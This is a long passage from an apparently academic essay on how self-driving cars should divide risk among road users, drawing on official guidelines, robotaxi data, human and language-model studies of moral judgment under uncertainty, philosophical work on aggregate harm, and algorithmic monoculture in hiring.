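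One objection is that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey replies that perhaps they should. Another objection is that even selfish self-driving cars might make everyone safer than today, and that customers might refuse to buy any other kind. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no improvement, but doubts that these are the only options, because companies could explain to customers that an impartial car is still much safer than driving themselves. This seems right, but Berkey's view also probably permits companies to sell selfish cars once a competitor has done so, which means the obligation would bind the industry only until one company broke it.

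### What official bodies have recommended

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and industry representatives to consider these questions. In its 2017 report, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving approved self-driving cars only if they cause less harm overall than human drivers. It also wanted them to drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible. Under the commission's rules, a car in an unavoidable crash must not select victims by personal features or offset one victim against another. People who help create the risks of traffic must also not sacrifice people who don't.

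The commission nevertheless allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasts this with a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save a larger number of people on the ground. The people on the plane are identifiable, whereas a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few.

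However, the commission requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure." Taken literally, this is the equality principle again. Suppose a human driver would expose each of the three people in the overtaking example to a risk of 20. Manoeuvre B lowers everyone's risk by 10, which satisfies the condition. Manoeuvre C lowers the risks by 12, 11 and 16, which is better for everyone but unequal. The commission reasons that the programming was in the victims' interest before anyone could identify them, but this supports C at least as well as B. It supports any program that makes each person safer, including A, which lowers the cyclist's risk by only 6. The commission admits that its members did not fully agree on when a car may minimise the number of deaths.

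In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a European Commission expert group recommends that no category of road user should be at greater risk from self-driving cars than from comparable conventional traffic. The test applies separately to each new model or software update, and environmental benefits or shorter traffic jams cannot make up for failing it.

The passenger-first program would pass this test, because it kills 19 cyclists, one fewer than conventional cars. But the group adds that cars should help to correct existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each category's share of injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer disproportionately, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, even if this leaves less space for others, as long as the total harm to those others doesn't rise above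 its present level. The passenger-first program would clearly fail this requirement, since cyclists would make up 95 percent of the dead. Even the balanced program would slightly increase their share, from 20 to 25 percent.

The group treats trolley-like dilemmas as extreme cases of dividing risk and does not try to specify the right outcome for each one. If a car has divided risk properly all along and nothing reasonable could have prevented the dilemma, its behaviour in the crash is acceptable by default. This is sensible because no one can say exactly when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma, but it also means that the earlier division of risk has to justify whatever happens later.

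The European group's recommendations can conflict with the responsibility discount in Geisslinger's software. The group wants cars to be especially careful around young children because their behaviour is unpredictable. But a child who runs into the road breaks a traffic rule, so the software could give the child's risk less weight. A designer could resolve the conflict by exempting children from the discount, if the sensors can recognise them reliably.

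### What robotaxis can tell us

Robotaxis operating without a driver now provide some evidence on how such cars affect different road users. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, an American robotaxi company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists. On those figures, neither group was worse off than in conventional traffic, as the European group's basic test requires.

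The figures do not measure how the cars divide risk. A car that brakes early and never gets distracted will injure fewer road users of every kind, whether or not its software favours the passenger in the few cases where the passenger's interests conflict with other people's. The passenger-first program also reduces deaths in both groups. Any count based on the car's own collisions could also omit crashes like the one in Country Road, which a car causes without being hit.

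The evidence from companies is suggestive but old. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. They also cite a 2016 article in *Car and Driver* saying that Mercedes-Benz would put the safety of people inside its self-driving cars ahead of that of pedestrians. The patent shows that engineers have thought of the technique, but not that any car on the road uses it, and a magazine report about future cars is even weaker evidence.

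The cars' driving logs would provide more direct evidence. If a company's cars move 20 centimetres closer to cyclists whenever there is a truck on the other side, the cars are transferring risk to the cyclists, whether an engineer chose that distance or a neural network learned it. Researchers could measure this shift without waiting for anyone to be injured. They would still need to estimate how much danger the 20 centimetres adds and decide how much of it the cyclist should have to bear.

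## How people and language models judge cases with uncertain outcomes

A survey can help set the weights in a car's cost function only if people's answers about risk reflect how they judge it. Keeling's proposal depends on a similar assumption, because it takes values from cases with certain outcomes and adds probabilities later. If people reason that way, their judgments about cases with certain outcomes should predict their judgments about cases with uncertain ones. For example, an action that is certain to kill one person should seem about as bad as one with a 1 percent chance of killing 100.

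Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, gave 140 college students dilemmas about killing one person to save many. Some versions described what "will" happen and others what "might" happen. The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when the outcomes were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither the change in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained the difference. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, uncertainty may lead people to give less weight to costs and benefits, rely more on rules, or worry more about potential losses. The word "might" is too vague to separate these possible causes because it doesn't specify a probability.

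### Readers who do not believe the stated outcome

The comparison also assumes that people who read "will" treat the outcome as certain. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested this with two cases. In the first, you are driving a truck beside a cliff when a car carrying five people stops in front of you, and you can hit either the car or a bystander. In the second, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent companion over a cliff. Among 112 online participants, 82 percent of those who read the first case thought it morally better to kill the one person, compared with 47 percent of those who read the second.

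Shou and Song also asked participants how likely each outcome was. In a second experiment, with 401 participants, the text stated explicitly who would die and who would not. Participants still gave the five people in the car only about a 74 percent chance of surviving if the truck hit the bystander. They gave the hostages about a 40 percent chance if the companion went over the cliff, which is reasonable, since a gangster may not keep his word. The better the chance they gave the five, the more likely they were to favour the killing. Some of those who refused to push may have wanted to save the most lives but doubted that the push would save any, in which case it would be wrong to classify everyone who refused as a deontologist.

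People might also make up low estimates afterwards to justify a refusal. To check this, Shou and Song asked some participants for their estimates before the moral question. They gave others a third option in which nobody died, such as negotiating with the gangster until the police arrived. About nine in ten chose that option, so they had no refusal to justify, but their estimates were similar.

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, extended the test to 18 common dilemmas, with 84 participants. Three of the dilemmas are already familiar:

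| | Average chance that the five survive if the one is killed | Participants who put that chance at 100 percent | Participants who thought killing the one was morally better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 84% | 42% | 55% |
| Footbridge | 69% | 11% | 24% |
| Transplant | 70% | 11% | 23% |

Doubts about whether the rescue would work explain only part of the gap between the switch and the footbridge. In Shou and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of favouring the killing were still about 3.5 times higher in "impersonal" cases like the switch than in "personal" ones like the footbridge, after adjusting for each participant's estimates. Beliefs about whether the one person would otherwise survive also mattered. In another dilemma, a baby's crying may give away a group of people in hiding. Participants thought killing the baby was about as likely to save the others as pushing the man off the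 footbridge was, yet 62 percent favoured killing the baby. They gave the baby only a 43 percent chance of surviving if nobody killed it, compared with 87 percent for the man on the footbridge.

In a second study, with 272 participants, Shou and colleagues replaced "will" with "100% chance". Support for killing rose in all seven dilemmas for which they list results, by 4 to 14 percentage points. It rose from 36 to 43 percent in the footbridge dilemma and from 78 to 82 percent in the switch dilemma. Many people evidently take "will" to mean something less than certain, although they may also be more likely to treat a dilemma as arithmetic when it includes percentages.

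*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants and finds that even when people are told explicitly what an action will do, they substitute their own intuitive estimates of the outcome. These estimates then influence their moral judgments, according to the conference summary, *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*. Experiments that compare "certain" with "uncertain" versions of a case therefore probably understate the effect of uncertainty, because many participants already doubt the certain version. Readers of philosophy may do the same, especially in the footbridge case, since it is hard to believe that a man's body would stop a trolley.

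### The same expected deaths at different odds

A better test states the probabilities and varies them. In *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a missile is heading by accident for a house full of people. Bob can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion may kill people standing in a field below. The researchers kept the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost constant while changing the odds:

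ER = (number saved × probability of saving them) / (number killed × probability of killing them).

In one of the studies, with 616 participants, the rescue was certain and the chance of killing the people in the field ranged from 1 to 100 percent. As the chance fell, the number of people in the field rose so that the expected number of deaths stayed the same. The chance made no significant difference to approval. When the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost was five to one, 86 percent of participants would kill one person for certain to save five, and 92 percent would accept a 1 percent chance of killing 100. Fewer people approved when Bob could expect to save only 1.25 lives for each one lost.

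This is what Keeling's separation of values from probabilities would predict. It is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary morality limits the probability of killing, because a 1 percent chance should then have been much more acceptable than a certainty. It is equally hard to reconcile with ex ante contractualism as an account of what people believe. Each person in the field faces a 1 percent risk of death in one version and certain death in the other, so the strongest individual complaint is 100 times weaker in the first, but participants did not respond to the difference.

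However, two opposite reactions could have cancelled out. The low-probability versions also threatened many more people at once, so participants may have preferred the lower risk to each person but feared that many would die together. Giving each of 100 people an independent 1 percent risk would keep the expected number of deaths the same and nearly eliminate the chance of many deaths at once. If approval rose, that would suggest people do care about each person's risk. The deaths in the field are also a side effect of the explosion, so the result may not apply to the footbridge case.

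The next study, with 603 participants, reversed the set-up. Bob's rocket would certainly kill someone, but the missile might miss the house anyway. This time the odds mattered a great deal, although the expected ratios were the same as before:

| Chance that the missile would hit the house | Would fire the rocket |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% |

Judgments about certain cases therefore predicted judgments about uncertain harm fairly well and judgments about uncertain rescue badly. Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that participants would accept about half as much expected good for a given harm if the good was certain. They suggest that this may reflect the same habit people show with money, where they tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value. Another explanation they suggest is that the duty to save people may be weaker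 than the duty not to kill them, which would leave more freedom to choose a sure rescue over an unlikely one.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that the judgments fit threshold deontology, the kind of view Huemer defends, on which enough good can outweigh a killing. The averages are consistent with this view, and more people approve as the ratio rises. But because each participant in the two missile studies judged only one scenario, the results don't show whether any one person applies a consistent threshold.

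People vary widely in how much risk they accept when a rescue might fail. Yeo (2024), in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, asked people to choose between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and rescuing fewer with a higher chance. A surprising number of respondents were neutral about risk or preferred the gamble. An algorithm built on the average answer would misrepresent many respondents' preferences.

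### Where people want the car to drive

Studies of self-driving cars have had similarly mixed results. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that, where the outcomes were certain, people thought it most moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. But people did not have a comparable preference for buying such a car, and they disapproved of regulations that would require one.

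Meder and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, objected that such dilemmas are too unrealistic to guide a car's design. They asked participants whether a car should stay in its lane or swerve when the outcomes were uncertain, sometimes giving the probabilities and sometimes not. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best result. More of them favoured swerving when the probabilities were unknown than when they were given. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants also thought staying in the lane was more moral for a self-driving car than for a human driver.

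When outcomes were certain, judgments favoured saving the larger number, which does not imply this preference for a default. The preference might express a moral objection to steering danger towards someone new. But people could also want cars to be predictable, or share Davnall's view that a car is less likely to lose control if it brakes in a straight line. Asking participants what they thought would happen after a swerve, as Shou and Song did with their cliff cases, would help distinguish these explanations.

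Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, dropped the choice between staying and swerving. In an online survey of 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, gender and federal state, each participant saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the car could hit only one of the other vehicles. Red bars showed the chance of each collision. The total chance was lowest in the middle of the lane and grew exponentially towards either side.

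Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the car themselves, although leaving the middle increased their own risk of death. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The middle minimises collisions, but it doesn't minimise deaths when one side has more people. Suppose that each step away from a vehicle reduces the chance of hitting it by the same proportion. Expected deaths are then lowest when the car is

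ln(*n*₁ / *n*₂) / 2*k*

steps from the middle, on the side with fewer people. Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers who would die in a collision on the more and less crowded sides, and *k* is the rate at which the chance falls with distance. With five people on one side, one on the other and nobody in the self-driving car, the logarithm is ln 5, or 1.61. A passenger in the self-driving car would die in either collision, which changes the ratio to six against two and the logarithm to 1.10. Someone who counted their own life like any other should therefore move about a third less when riding in the car, while a selfish passenger should stay in the middle. Participants moved about a quarter less for each extra person when they were on board, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their answers are at least closer to impartial counting than to selfishness.

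Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when harm is only a risk than when it is certain. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's participants also approved of sacrificing the passenger when they imagined themselves in the car. They were reluctant when asked about buying such cars or requiring them by regulation. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is closer to the moral question than to the questions about buying or regulation. Their participants also had nothing to lose, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

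The participants seem to have understood the task. When Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back, 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle was safest for the passenger. But an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl (2022), reports that 4,104 people started the survey and that fewer than half answered the two control questions correctly, which was required to finish it. The remaining sample matches the German population in age and gender but probably not in its grasp of probabilities, which is a drawback if the answers are meant to represent what the public wants.

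### Tests that change the form of the case for language models

The classic-form tests gave each language model one decision with stated outcomes. Three tests from 2026 change the number of decisions, the list of options or the certainty of success.

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which people could spend money to reduce the electric shocks that another person received. They gave five text versions to 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. Two versions asked for a single decision. The other three asked how much to spend in each of several rounds, and one of these described the other person's hand jerking after each shock.

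| Average money kept | One decision | Repeated, no description of pain | Repeated, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | £0.36 | £7.31 | £4.86 |
| GPT-4o | £0 | £10.00 | £3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | £0 | £8.97 | £6.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | £0 | £10.00 | £1.38 |
| Qwen-Max | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Most models gave up everything when they decided once but kept a good deal when they decided repeatedly. A tester who used only the first format would have rated nearly all of them as selfless. But the wording of the question also differed. The single-decision prompt was "What would you choose to do?", while in the repeated version the model had to state how much it chose to spend on that trial. Himmelreich's results suggest that a change in wording alone can reverse a model's answers. Asking for an amount in a single-decision version would show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

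The description of pain is a cleaner comparison, since the model still decided how much to spend in each round. It reduced the average amount kept by £2.46, and the reduction was significant in four models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to words about harm, and contrast them with people, who kept more money as the situation became more real. But their introduction reports the opposite result for the same human experiment, so the contrast is doubtful until someone runs matched tests on people and models. The test also doesn't involve uncertain outcomes, because more spending reliably means weaker shocks.

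Adding options to a dilemma greatly changes what both people and models choose. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 dilemmas, about half from film plots and half about situations that an AI system might face. Each dilemma had two original options, and the researchers added a compromise, which keeps something from each side, and a "reframed" option, which changes the terms of the conflict. Human judges and 15 models then chose among all four. The compromise was the most common choice for people and for most models, though neither group often chose an added option when someone's safety was at stake.

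People wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human judges chose an added option about equally often in both sets, 60 and 62 percent of the time. The models did so 41 percent of the time when people had written the options and 82 percent when GPT-5 had. The gap was almost as large for other companies' models as for GPT-5, so a preference by GPT-5 for its own writing would not fully explain it. The two sets contained different dilemmas, however, so Choi and colleagues describe the gap but don't treat it as proof that authorship caused it.

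Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write alternatives. They evaluated those from three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, and judges generally preferred them to the alternatives people had written. The models' proposals were better constructed but tended to be less practical. Practicality matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a compromise is attractive only if it is likely to work. The options in the test were short statements of what to do, without odds of success, so a preference for the compromise could reflect either good moral judgment or optimism. Researchers could distinguish between the two by stating that the compromise has a 60 percent chance of failing and then varying that number.

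Some of the dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) include an option that can fail. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas from every combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. In the 150 dilemmas with one of these complications, the first option is guaranteed and the second has a 50 percent failure rate. They kept the 196 dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed most, to test whether a model can predict, without reasoning step by step, the choice it will make after such reasoning. Models predicted their own choices better than other models did. But Naphade and colleagues do not report separate results for the dilemmas with a possible failure, and the failure rate is always 50 percent, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether models would choose differently if failure were more or less likely.

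None of these three tests varies the odds step by step, as the missile studies did with people. A tester could easily reuse the missile scenario by giving a model every combination of odds and ratio many times, which would show whether that model has a stable threshold. The human studies could not show this for any individual because each participant saw only one version.

### Moral concern or a mistake about probability

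Someone who refuses to kill one person for a 1 percent chance of saving 500 may have a good moral reason, that the victim will almost certainly die for nothing, or may be treating 1 percent as zero. Both lead to the same answer in the missile study. To tell them apart, we could describe the choice as a rule for 10,000 towns, each facing its own missile. Killing one person for each town would kill 10,000 people and save about 50,000. Anyone who had ignored the 1 percent should now change their mind, while someone who objects to needless deaths can still point out that about 9,900 of the victims would die for nothing.

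Another approach is to use the same probabilities in a case without moral stakes. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, did this after finding that people's moral judgments could depend on the starting risk even when the expected harm was the same. In their first study, with 1,019 participants, Harry could save two people by raising the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points, which adds one expected death whatever the starting risk. Average support, on a scale from −5 to 5, was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 percent and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 percent. The starting risk made no such difference when Harry instead killed one person to reduce the risk to eight others.

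In a later study, participants did not show the same pattern with money, for either losses or gains, so the pattern is probably not just due to people being bad at handling percentages. The difference also grew when participants saw the two versions side by side, whereas a careless mistake should shrink once the comparison is obvious. This is fairly good evidence of a moral concern. Participants may have objected to taking away the bystanders' last chance of survival, which resembles Steuwer's objection to dooming people.

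The objection may instead come from a mistake. Participants who read "from 75% to 100%" may have compared four certain deaths with two lives saved, forgetting that three of the four people would probably have died anyway. A researcher could check by asking participants how many extra deaths the plan would cause. If those who correctly answer "one" still object, this mistake cannot be their reason.

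Researchers should record what participants believe about the odds, as Shou and Song did, because a participant who distrusts the stated odds may be reasoning well from different ones. They can then check whether the effect of risk remains after accounting for those beliefs. It would also help to express the same odds as percentages and as frequencies, since "1 percent" and "one in 100" are morally equivalent. Krügel and Uhl's survey offers weak evidence that reflection matters. Participants who solved a well-known arithmetic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer gave more weight to the number of passengers, but only when the self-driving car was empty.

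The same checks are easier to run on a language model. A tester can ask it for the expected number of deaths, replace lives with money, reword the odds and repeat every question hundreds of times. A model that calculates correctly and still treats uncertain rescues as worth less may have picked up this human habit from its training data, whether or not the habit is justified.

Even a preference that passes every check could be wrong. Yeo examines whether the way people's moral risk preferences vary with the probabilities is a reason to distrust those preferences. The answer would determine how a carmaker should use a survey of them. If people undervalue unlikely rescues because they misjudge small probabilities, the car's software should ignore that bias and use the correct probabilities. If they object to exposing someone to serious danger for a benefit that will probably never come, the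 software's cost function should include a term for that objection.

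## Harm that builds up from many choices and many agents

A car's cost function compares manoeuvres one at a time, but small risks add up over a fleet, as in the example of cars that pass cyclists ten centimetres closer. Suppose that one way of merging onto a motorway has one chance in ten million of killing someone. A driver who merges this way once can reasonably ignore the risk, but a fleet that does it a billion times should expect to kill 100 people. We should therefore judge merging this way as a policy, by comparing it with the other policies the fleet could follow.

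Suppose that waiting for a bigger gap takes two seconds longer and prevents 80 of the 100 deaths. Over a billion merges the delays add up to about 63 years, which is little compared with 80 lives. A careful person could reach the same conclusion from a single merge, because an 8 in 100 million chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of about 100 seconds, far more than the two-second delay. Considering the policy rather than the single act still matters, because people round such small risks down to zero, and because each act in a series can fall within a risk limit that the whole series exceeds, as in Two Skiers.

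### One program in many cars

Human drivers also merge billions of times, and people have long asked careless ones, "What if everyone did that?" The question is hypothetical for a human driver, since her merging doesn't change how anyone else merges. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, sets this test aside as unattractive to consequentialists, because it judges one act by the results of many others. His objection doesn't apply to a carmaker, whose program is a policy for every car, as Jaques pointed out. An engineer's single decision to change the merging rule actually changes how all those cars merge.

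Copies of a program also share its mistakes. Suppose the one in ten million figure reflects a 1 percent chance that the program has a flaw, and that the flaw gives each merge a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is still 100, but the fleet will now kill either nobody or about 10,000 people. A billion merges by human drivers with different habits would be very unlikely to end at either extreme. But a carmaker can release the program gradually. If the flaw is there, the first million merges should kill about ten people, and the company can then halt the release.

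### Beans and switches

When a single program causes the harm, somebody makes the decision that produces the total harm, but in many other cases nobody does, and each contributor can say that the harm would have happened anyway.

In a 1975 example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a hundred villagers are each about to eat 100 baked beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. Every bandit has plainly harmed someone. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but now each bandit can say that nobody notices the loss of one bean.

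Glover thought that the second raid was as bad as the first. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains the principle of divisibility he drew from this. When individual contributions are too small to detect, we should count each one as a fraction of the harm instead of as zero. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch. Glover did not apply the principle to outcomes with a sharp cut-off, such as elections, where votes beyond a majority change nothing. He also warned against the "size illusion" of dismissing a donation because it won't end a famine, when it may still save someone's life.

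Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), are a harder case. Each of a thousand torturers used to have one victim and turn up the current on that victim's machine in a thousand tiny steps. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Kagan simplifies the case to one victim and a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person.

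The torturers have a better excuse than the bandits. A villager who loses a bean has less food whether or not he notices, but pain probably can't get worse without feeling worse. If it can't, and if the victim can't feel the difference one switch makes no matter how many others have already been flipped, then no torturer makes the victim worse off. A consequentialist would then have to say that none of the thousand torturers did anything wrong.

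One possible solution is to give each person an equal share of the blame for what the group does. Kagan borrows a counterexample from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each is responsible for five of the lives, the fifth person should join in rather than save someone else who will otherwise die. But then 25 people survive instead of 26. That is a good reason not to use equal shares as a guide to action, but it doesn't refute Glover's principle, because the rescue has a sharp cut-off. Another possible solution is to say that the group has a duty to stop. Kagan's worry is that no single torturer is the group, and it isn't clear how the group's duty becomes his.

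### Kagan's reply from expected effects

Kagan's own solution begins with cases in which a small number of acts trigger the harm and the rest do nothing. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, one crate for every 25 sold. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than anyone enjoys eating it. Most purchases have no effect on the order:

| Chickens sold, including yours | Crates ordered | Crates ordered if you had not bought one | Effect of your purchase |
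|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 25 more chickens |
| 51 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 67 | 2 | 2 | None |

When the total is exactly 50, all fifty customers can truthfully say that 25 fewer chickens would have suffered if they had bought something else. When it is 67, nobody can, including the fiftieth customer, because someone else would have taken that place. A customer who has no idea what the total will be has one chance in 25 of making a difference to 25 chickens:

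1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The crate size cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it. Kagan concludes that buying a chicken has bad expected results even though it usually has no effect. He accepts that the argument fails for someone who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day.

This does not yet help with the torturers, because no switch seems to trigger anything. Kagan argues that at least one switch must. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all thousand on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, his answer could never change. So at least one switch makes a difference he can feel, nobody knows which one, and each torturer runs some risk of flipping it.

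### Two objections to Kagan

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky denies that every such case contains a trigger. "In pain" is a vague description, like "bald". In the middle of the scale, the victim may say "no" at one setting and "yes" at the next only because he has to say something, even though he feels no difference between them. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* raises the possibility that when there is no sharp cut-off, there is no fact about whether a particular total is harmful.

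Kagan could give up the sharp line and keep most of his conclusion. If we asked the victim many times at every setting whether they were in pain, the share of "yes" answers would rise from zero to 100 percent over the thousand switches, an average of 0.1 percentage points per switch. Each torturer would then make it slightly more likely that the victim is in pain at any given moment. This argument works only if the answers reflect how the victim feels, which Nefsky could dispute, but it is more believable than the claim that nobody contributed anything.

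Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, attacks the arithmetic in the cases that do have triggers. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. There is a real trigger, but anyone who knows these facts also knows that one more sale will almost certainly not set it off. In general,

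expected effect = size of the extra order × probability that sales are exactly one short of the trigger.

The extra order is 5,000 shirts, so Kagan's answer of one shirt per purchase requires each purchase to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering it. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The probability of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and a purchase adds about 0.00000006 shirts on average. If the mean were 18,000, a purchase would add about four shirts on average.

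Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like Richard's business. Shops throw away unsold meat, which absorbs small changes in demand. Ranchers base the size of their herds mainly on their land, feed and finances, so a one-cent change in the price of beef would hardly affect it. Similarly, a single vote is unlikely to change the result of an election with a clear favourite. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of a single purchase is usually much closer to zero than to the average effect of all purchases.

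He is right that nobody can work out the expected effect from the crate size alone, but it is less clear that the effect is usually close to zero. A shop that keeps throwing away more meat than it planned to will eventually order less, so the buffers also respond to demand. Allan Gibbard pointed out that the effect of many people acting together is the sum of the differences each would make if they acted one after another. If a million purchases lead to a million more chickens, each purchase must add one chicken on average, so if some add none, others must add more than one. A shopper who claims that her purchase adds none needs evidence about where demand stands now.

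Even a correct estimate of expected harm may not settle how people should act. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky presents a dilemma for the expected-effects approach to greenhouse gases. If the expected harm of one car journey is negligible, the approach implies that nobody has to drive less. If the harm is significant, it implies that almost every journey made for pleasure is wrong. Nefsky thinks we need an imperfect duty, which requires people to do enough over time but doesn't require any particular act. On this view, we should judge a pattern of choices, as with the merging cars, but here no engineer sets the pattern for all drivers at once.

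### Who answers for the result

Unlike the torturers, people who work in large organisations often do different things and don't know what they are part of. *The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking*, published in Communications of the ACM, asks what Foot's tram company was doing before the brakes failed. Did the tram have a horn? Had somebody cut the maintenance budget, and had the driver rested between shifts? Each question leads to a different person, and perhaps none of these people did anything very bad. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

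Responsibility is hard to divide even when we know exactly what everyone did. Suppose a faulty brake reaches the track only if the designers, the mechanics and the inspectors all miss the fault, and each group misses 1 fault in 100. Then 1 fault per million gets through. If each group, trusting the other two, relaxes until it misses 1 in 10, 1,000 faults per million get through. A group that relaxed on its own would have added 9 per million, while the last of the three to relax adds 900. All three lowered their standards by the same amount, so the difference depends entirely on what the others did.

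The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the problem to networks that include software. He uses the term "distributed moral action" for a good or bad result that comes from the interactions of many agents, human or artificial, whose individual acts are morally neutral or nearly so. Floridi proposes to hold everyone who contributed to a bad result fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. Strict liability works in a similar way when it makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence. Floridi wants to give each contributor a reason to prevent further bad results.

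This might work well for the three groups at the tram company, since each would start checking on the other two. It would be a poor way to treat millions of shoppers, who can't monitor one another and couldn't have known which purchase mattered. Software can't pay compensation, so its share has to fall on whoever built or deployed it.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Suppose three employers use hiring software to screen the same three applicants, and each employer rejects one. If they use different models, they may each reject a different person, which leaves everyone with two interviews. If they use the same model, all three reject the same person, who gets no interviews. Either way, each employer's records show one rejection and two interviews.

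Computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. The feared result is outcome homogenisation, which *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines as people or groups receiving only negative outcomes from every model they encounter. This can happen even when the models share only some components.

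The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026). They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendations from the algorithms. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent received none. As a rough comparison, if every position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate, about 3 percent and 0.02 percent would have received none. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that far more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

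The repeated rejections arose partly because employers shared 42 of the models and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for any further applications within 330 days. But some applicants may have been weaker than others, which would also produce repeated rejections. Bommasani and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections matched what chance would predict. This comparison is limited because the economists designed the applications to be equally appealing, which gave companies much less reason to agree about whom to reject.

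A simulation suggests that some other models would have recommended the excluded applicants. When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with all 495 available models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But among positions that similar people apply for, an applicant would have to apply to about 25 to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

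Using different language models would not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings were independent, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

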